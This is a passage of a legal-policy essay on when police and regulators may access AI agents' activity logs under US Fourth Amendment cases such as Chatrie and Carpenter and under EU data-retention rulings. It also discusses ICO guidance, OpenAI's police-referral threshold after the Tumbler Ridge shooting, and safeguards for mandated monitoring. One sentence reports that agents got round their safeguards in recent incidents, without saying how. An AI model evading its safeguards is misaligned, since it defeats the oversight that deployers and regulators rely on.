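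The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to turn on the Google service that recorded his location. On 29 June 2026, six of the nine justices decided that obtaining the data was a search, one of them for different reasons. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that almost everything people do on a smartphone involves opting in to something, and that they do not give up their privacy by using their phones in ordinary ways. She compared the location data to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which people regard as their own even when Google stores them.

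### An agent's log under *Carpenter*

The Supreme Court has not yet decided a case about an AI agent's log. De Mello Barreto summarizes *Carpenter* as three factors that lower courts have used for other digital records: how revealing the information is, how broad and comprehensive it is, and whether its collection is inescapable and automatic.

A full log of an agent's activity reveals more than location data. A translator's phone location might show that she visited a clinic, while her agent's log contains her blood-pressure diagnosis and her wish to hide it from her husband. The more of her life she delegates to the agent, the more the log covers, and investigators could search it years later.

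In 2025, de Mello Barreto thought the third factor gave the weakest case for protection, because people consciously choose to put questions to an AI system. Agents weaken that objection, since the translator types one instruction and the software records dozens of pages and actions that she never sees. *Chatrie* weakens it too, because the majority refused to treat opting in to a service as agreeing to share everything it records. However, the justices relied heavily on the fact that people can hardly live without phones, and an agent is easier to do without, since the translator can still prepare her own tax return.

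Full logs of personal agents would therefore probably be protected. A bare list of payments might not be, because the majority distinguished bank records from location data and did not overrule *Miller*. Police might then need a warrant for the deployer's record of a €48 purchase but not for the bank's record of the same payment.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result in *Chatrie* but would have treated the data as Chatrie's property. Google called the data the user's information in its terms, and Chatrie could edit, export or delete it. On that view, the translator would have a good claim to an agent's memory that she can view and delete, but a weaker one to an internal audit log that the deployer never shows her. A change in the app's terms of service could then affect her constitutional rights.

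In February 2026, a federal district judge in New York held in *United States v. Heppner* that attorney–client privilege did not cover a defendant's exchanges with Claude, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose them. The case concerned privilege rather than the need for a warrant, but another judge could use similar reasoning to allow access to an agent's log without one.

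*Chatrie* also left open whether the warrant was valid. The answer will matter to anyone designing access to agent records, because a sensible design could resemble Google's process, which released data without names, then more detail on fewer people, then names. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson noted in her separate opinion that the police first asked for more data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. The warrant let the officers choose whom to examine more closely. If a tax authority moved from a count of faulty returns to individual logs and then to names, her reasoning would require a judge to approve each step.

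Courts can admit evidence from an unlawful search if the police relied on a warrant in good faith, so Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought the ruling would not affect Chatrie's conviction. The ruling also does not settle whether an agency may buy similar data from a broker, because the police in that case had demanded the data from a company.

### Inspecting the deployer

A regulator may want to inspect a deployer without suspecting any of its users. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed warrantless inspections of a car junkyard because it was a "closely regulated" business. Under the ruling, the government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, the inspections must be necessary, and the law must limit inspectors' discretion well enough to take the place of a warrant.

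*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) is closer to the case of an agent log. Los Angeles required hotels to record details of their guests, keep the records for 90 days and show them to the police on demand. The Court left the record-keeping duty in place but struck down the duty to show the records on demand, because a hotel that refused could be punished before a neutral party had reviewed the request. The Court also listed only four industries that it had treated as closely regulated: alcohol, firearms, mining and car junkyards.

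Deployers are more like hotels than junkyards. An American regulator could probably require them to keep a register of agents, but it would have to let a deployer object to a demand for records before punishing it for refusing. This right belongs to the deployer, which may not want to challenge its regulator to protect the translator's privacy. If the deployer hands over her records without objecting, she has to rely on her own rights under *Carpenter* or on a statute.

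### European limits on compulsory retention

European judges have been stricter about laws that make companies keep records of everyone. A 2006 directive required phone and internet companies to store data on who communicated with whom, when and from where, for between six months and two years. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union struck it down. The directive covered people with no connection to serious crime, and it did not require a court or independent body to approve access.

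The Court applied the same principle to national laws in *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), ruling that governments may not order the general and indiscriminate retention of such data to fight crime. They may order targeted retention, for example of data from certain places or groups of people, to fight serious crime. Except in urgent cases, officials need approval from a court or independent body before they read the data. They must also notify the people affected once doing so would no longer harm the investigation.

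*La Quadrature du Net* (2020) added exceptions. A government may order general retention for a limited time, subject to independent review, if it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. The Court also allowed general retention of internet addresses for a limited period to fight serious crime. The time limit on national security orders has been rather weak in practice, because France issued a one-year order in 2021 and renewed it in each of the following years.

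These rulings concern communications companies, and a court might not classify an agent's deployer as one. But the judges based the rulings on the rights to privacy and data protection in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which would also apply to an EU law on agents' logs. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the Court noted in the old directive's favour that it did not cover the content of messages, but a full agent log is mostly content. The table gives predictions, since no court has ruled on these duties for agents.

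| What the law makes companies keep | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Test results and versions of an app | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |
| Agents' payments above a high threshold | Probably lawful, as with banks | Probably lawful, since banks already keep similar records |
| Event logs of high-risk agents, for safety | Probably lawful, though police might need a warrant to read them | Probably lawful, but police access would need independent approval |
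| Full logs of everyone's agents, for the police | Doubtful | Almost certainly unlawful |

The AI Act's logging duties belong in the third row. Their six-month minimum matches that of the annulled directive, but they apply only to high-risk systems, serve mainly to monitor how a system works, and do not override data protection law. They would be much more like the directive if a government extended them to all agents and gave the police routine access to the logs.

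Even a voluntary search can be unlawful in Europe. EU law on the confidentiality of communications had a temporary exception that let companies scan messages for child sexual abuse material. Buza and Giardini (2026) report in *Global Digital Policy Roundup* that it expired after the European Parliament voted not to extend it. EU governments had wanted to make the exception permanent, according to Buza and Giardini's 2025 roundup, and negotiations on a lasting law were continuing in April. The American approach of leaving companies free to search therefore does not transfer easily to Europe.

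### Data-protection regulators on agents

Data-protection law also limits what a deployer may do with records before any official asks for them. Britain's data-protection regulator, the ICO, opened a call for evidence on agents in October 2026. It also confirmed that it had questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute about recent incidents in which agents reportedly got round their safeguards.

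Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) summarises the positions the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has taken so far. Deployers should register each agent to an owner and give it a fixed purpose and permissions. They should be able to tell when an agent is operating and reconstruct what happened if it behaves unexpectedly, and the ICO recommends logging for this. Approving one step in a chain of automated decisions does not necessarily count as meaningful human involvement in the result. The reviewer should understand the system and have the authority to change the outcome.

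Other positions would restrict what the translator's deployer does with her clinic bill. An agent's ability to find a new use for personal data does not make that use compatible with the original purpose, so the deployer could not turn a bill found during tax work into a sales lead for health insurance. Her instruction to file a return also does not provide a legal basis for everything the agent does afterwards. This matters too for the clinic's receptionist and the translator's sister, who gave no instructions.

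Asking firms to log enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions conflicts somewhat with asking them to keep personal data to a minimum. Mondaq (2026) warns that a business may be unable to honour a deletion request if personal data remain in an agent's memory or logs. The ICO could ease this by specifying which parts of a log a deployer should keep and for how long. Malcolm (2026), in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, promises guidance in spring 2027, and a statutory code on AI and automated decisions will follow. The ICO's positions mainly concern how companies use data, so they do not settle when the police may demand a log.

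The Global Privacy Assembly, a group of data-protection authorities from around the world, adopted a resolution on agents at its meeting in Brussels in November 2026. Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, wrote it, and the ICO co-sponsored it. According to LSDI's *IA agentica, la GPA richiama la supervisione umana*, the resolution calls for compliance with data-protection duties and for human oversight. It builds on a 2025 resolution on human oversight of AI decisions, which the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) expected to become more relevant as agents spread. Assembly resolutions do not change any country's law, but they indicate what the authorities that enforce those laws are likely to ask for.

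### When an AI company tells the police

The police may get much of their information about AI users from companies that volunteer it. American law lets a communications provider disclose a user's messages if it reasonably believes someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. De Mello Barreto notes that AI companies have no clear duty to do so, which leaves each company to choose its own threshold.

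OpenAI's threshold for referring users to the police became a public issue after an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. An automated review had flagged references to gun violence in the attacker's ChatGPT conversations, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. Employees discussed telling the police but decided against it, and the company banned the account in June 2025. Geist (2026) explains in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that OpenAI's rules called for a referral only if there was an "imminent and credible risk" that the user would seriously injure someone, and that the company decided this case did not meet that standard.

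Bruno (2026) reports in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* that OpenAI later told Canadian ministers that under its revised rules it would refer the same account to the police. The company had also found a second account and reported it to the police. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September, alleging that it should have alerted the police before the attack. The courts have not decided whether OpenAI is legally responsible, and Bruno cautions against assuming that one report would certainly have prevented the shooting.

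Ridder (2026) reports in *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* that the government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June. The bill would require chatbot companies to act responsibly. According to Bruno, they would have to reduce the risk of harmful output, interrupt certain crisis conversations to direct the user to human help, and publish safety plans under the supervision of a new commission. He does not describe any duty to call the police.

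British Columbia's attorney general has also asked for a change to the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). On 29 September Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant the existing bill (The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026). That bill was still before Parliament in late September, more than seven months after the shooting.

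Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, opposes lowering the threshold for compulsory reporting. He argues that it would encourage companies to watch their users more closely and expose harmless people to police investigations. The same logic would apply to emails and stored documents. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 million people use chatbots, one in 1,000 writes something alarming in a year, and ten of these people go on to attack someone. A duty to report every alarming conversation would give the police 10,000 names to find those ten people. Some families would reasonably think that worthwhile, but the police would have little time for each name, and people with violent thoughts might stop mentioning them to chatbots that could direct them to help.

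Geist would rather require companies to be open about their standards and judge the companies by whether they follow those standards. This seems a better starting point than compulsory reports, though openness alone would not have changed OpenAI's decision in June 2025. An independent body could also examine a sample of cases just below the threshold, without sending those users' names to the police. Agents will make these decisions more frequent. They may also make them easier, because a log of an agent buying ammunition is better evidence of a plan than a violent conversation is.

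### How similar safeguards have fared

De Mello Barreto speculates that a law requiring AI companies to monitor users for catastrophic misuse, such as work on biological weapons, might include several safeguards. Most of these have precedents in other fields.

He would have software look only for predefined signs of specific dangers. Even a narrow trigger can widen with time, as the threshold for reporting cash transactions to the US government has. It has stayed at $10,000 since the 1970s, when that was worth roughly $75,000 in today's money, so the requirement now covers much more ordinary business without any vote to extend it. A precise trigger can also flag innocent people. In 2021 Google's software flagged a photograph that a father in San Francisco had taken of his small son for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account. A law on agents should adjust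 its thresholds automatically and give people a way to reverse actions taken by companies as well as by the police.

De Mello Barreto would also bar companies from sending the government bulk transfers of conversations that the software has not flagged. Congress tried something similar in 2015, when it left Americans' phone records with the phone companies and let the National Security Agency request only those connected to approved targets. In 2017 the agency still collected more than 534 million call records, including duplicates, from orders covering 40 targets. The law let it collect the records of each target's contacts as well as the target's own. A ban on bulk transfer of agents' logs would therefore need to limit how many people one request can reach.

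Deletion is most secure when the company no longer holds the data. In July 2025 Google moved its location histories onto users' devices, and it told the U.S. Supreme Court that it could no longer answer warrants like the one in *Chatrie*. A deletion date is less secure because a court can order the company to keep data it still holds. In May 2025 a court hearing *The New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted, and the order remained in force until September. De Mello Barreto would let a warrant override deletion. A legislature would also have to decide whether a private lawsuit could do so, given that the translator might one day need her own log as evidence.

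Bans on using data for other purposes have a mixed record, as Singapore's broken assurance about its Covid-19 tracing data suggests. The FBI may search messages that American intelligence agencies collect from foreigners abroad, but only to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. A court opinion released in 2023 revealed that the FBI had searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, although only eight of the search terms had a sufficient link to foreign influence. After that search, the FBI changed its software so that staff had to opt in to searching this data, among other reforms, and its searches for Americans' information fell by more than 90% between 2021 and 2022. The ban seems to have worked better once the software required this extra step.

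De Mello Barreto's ban would stop the police from using evidence of lesser crimes that a monitor found by accident. The ban will be hard to defend when the evidence concerns a murder, and Singapore's parliament did not try to defend such a ban. A short list of exceptions, written in advance and each requiring a judge's approval, would probably last longer than an absolute ban that politicians abandon after the first terrible case.

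Independent review exposed the FBI's searches because a court was supervising the programme. Review by a board is easier to disable. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had reviewed the bulk collection of phone records, lost its quorum in January 2025 when President Trump removed its three Democratic members. A body that oversees agents' records needs members whom the government cannot dismiss at will. The law could also suspend monitoring automatically whenever the body cannot meet.

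A right to sue can be powerful if people know that somebody has misused their data. Illinois requires companies to obtain written consent before collecting fingerprints or face scans, and it lets people sue for fixed damages without proving a financial loss. Mondaq reports that this has exposed companies to claims of more than $100 million. A right to sue is harder to use against secret surveillance. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by lawyers, journalists and rights groups because they could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or certainly would. If officials read the translator's log without telling her, she would have the same difficulty. A right to sue would therefore help her only if officials had to notify her once the investigation no longer required secrecy, as European law already requires for phone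 records.
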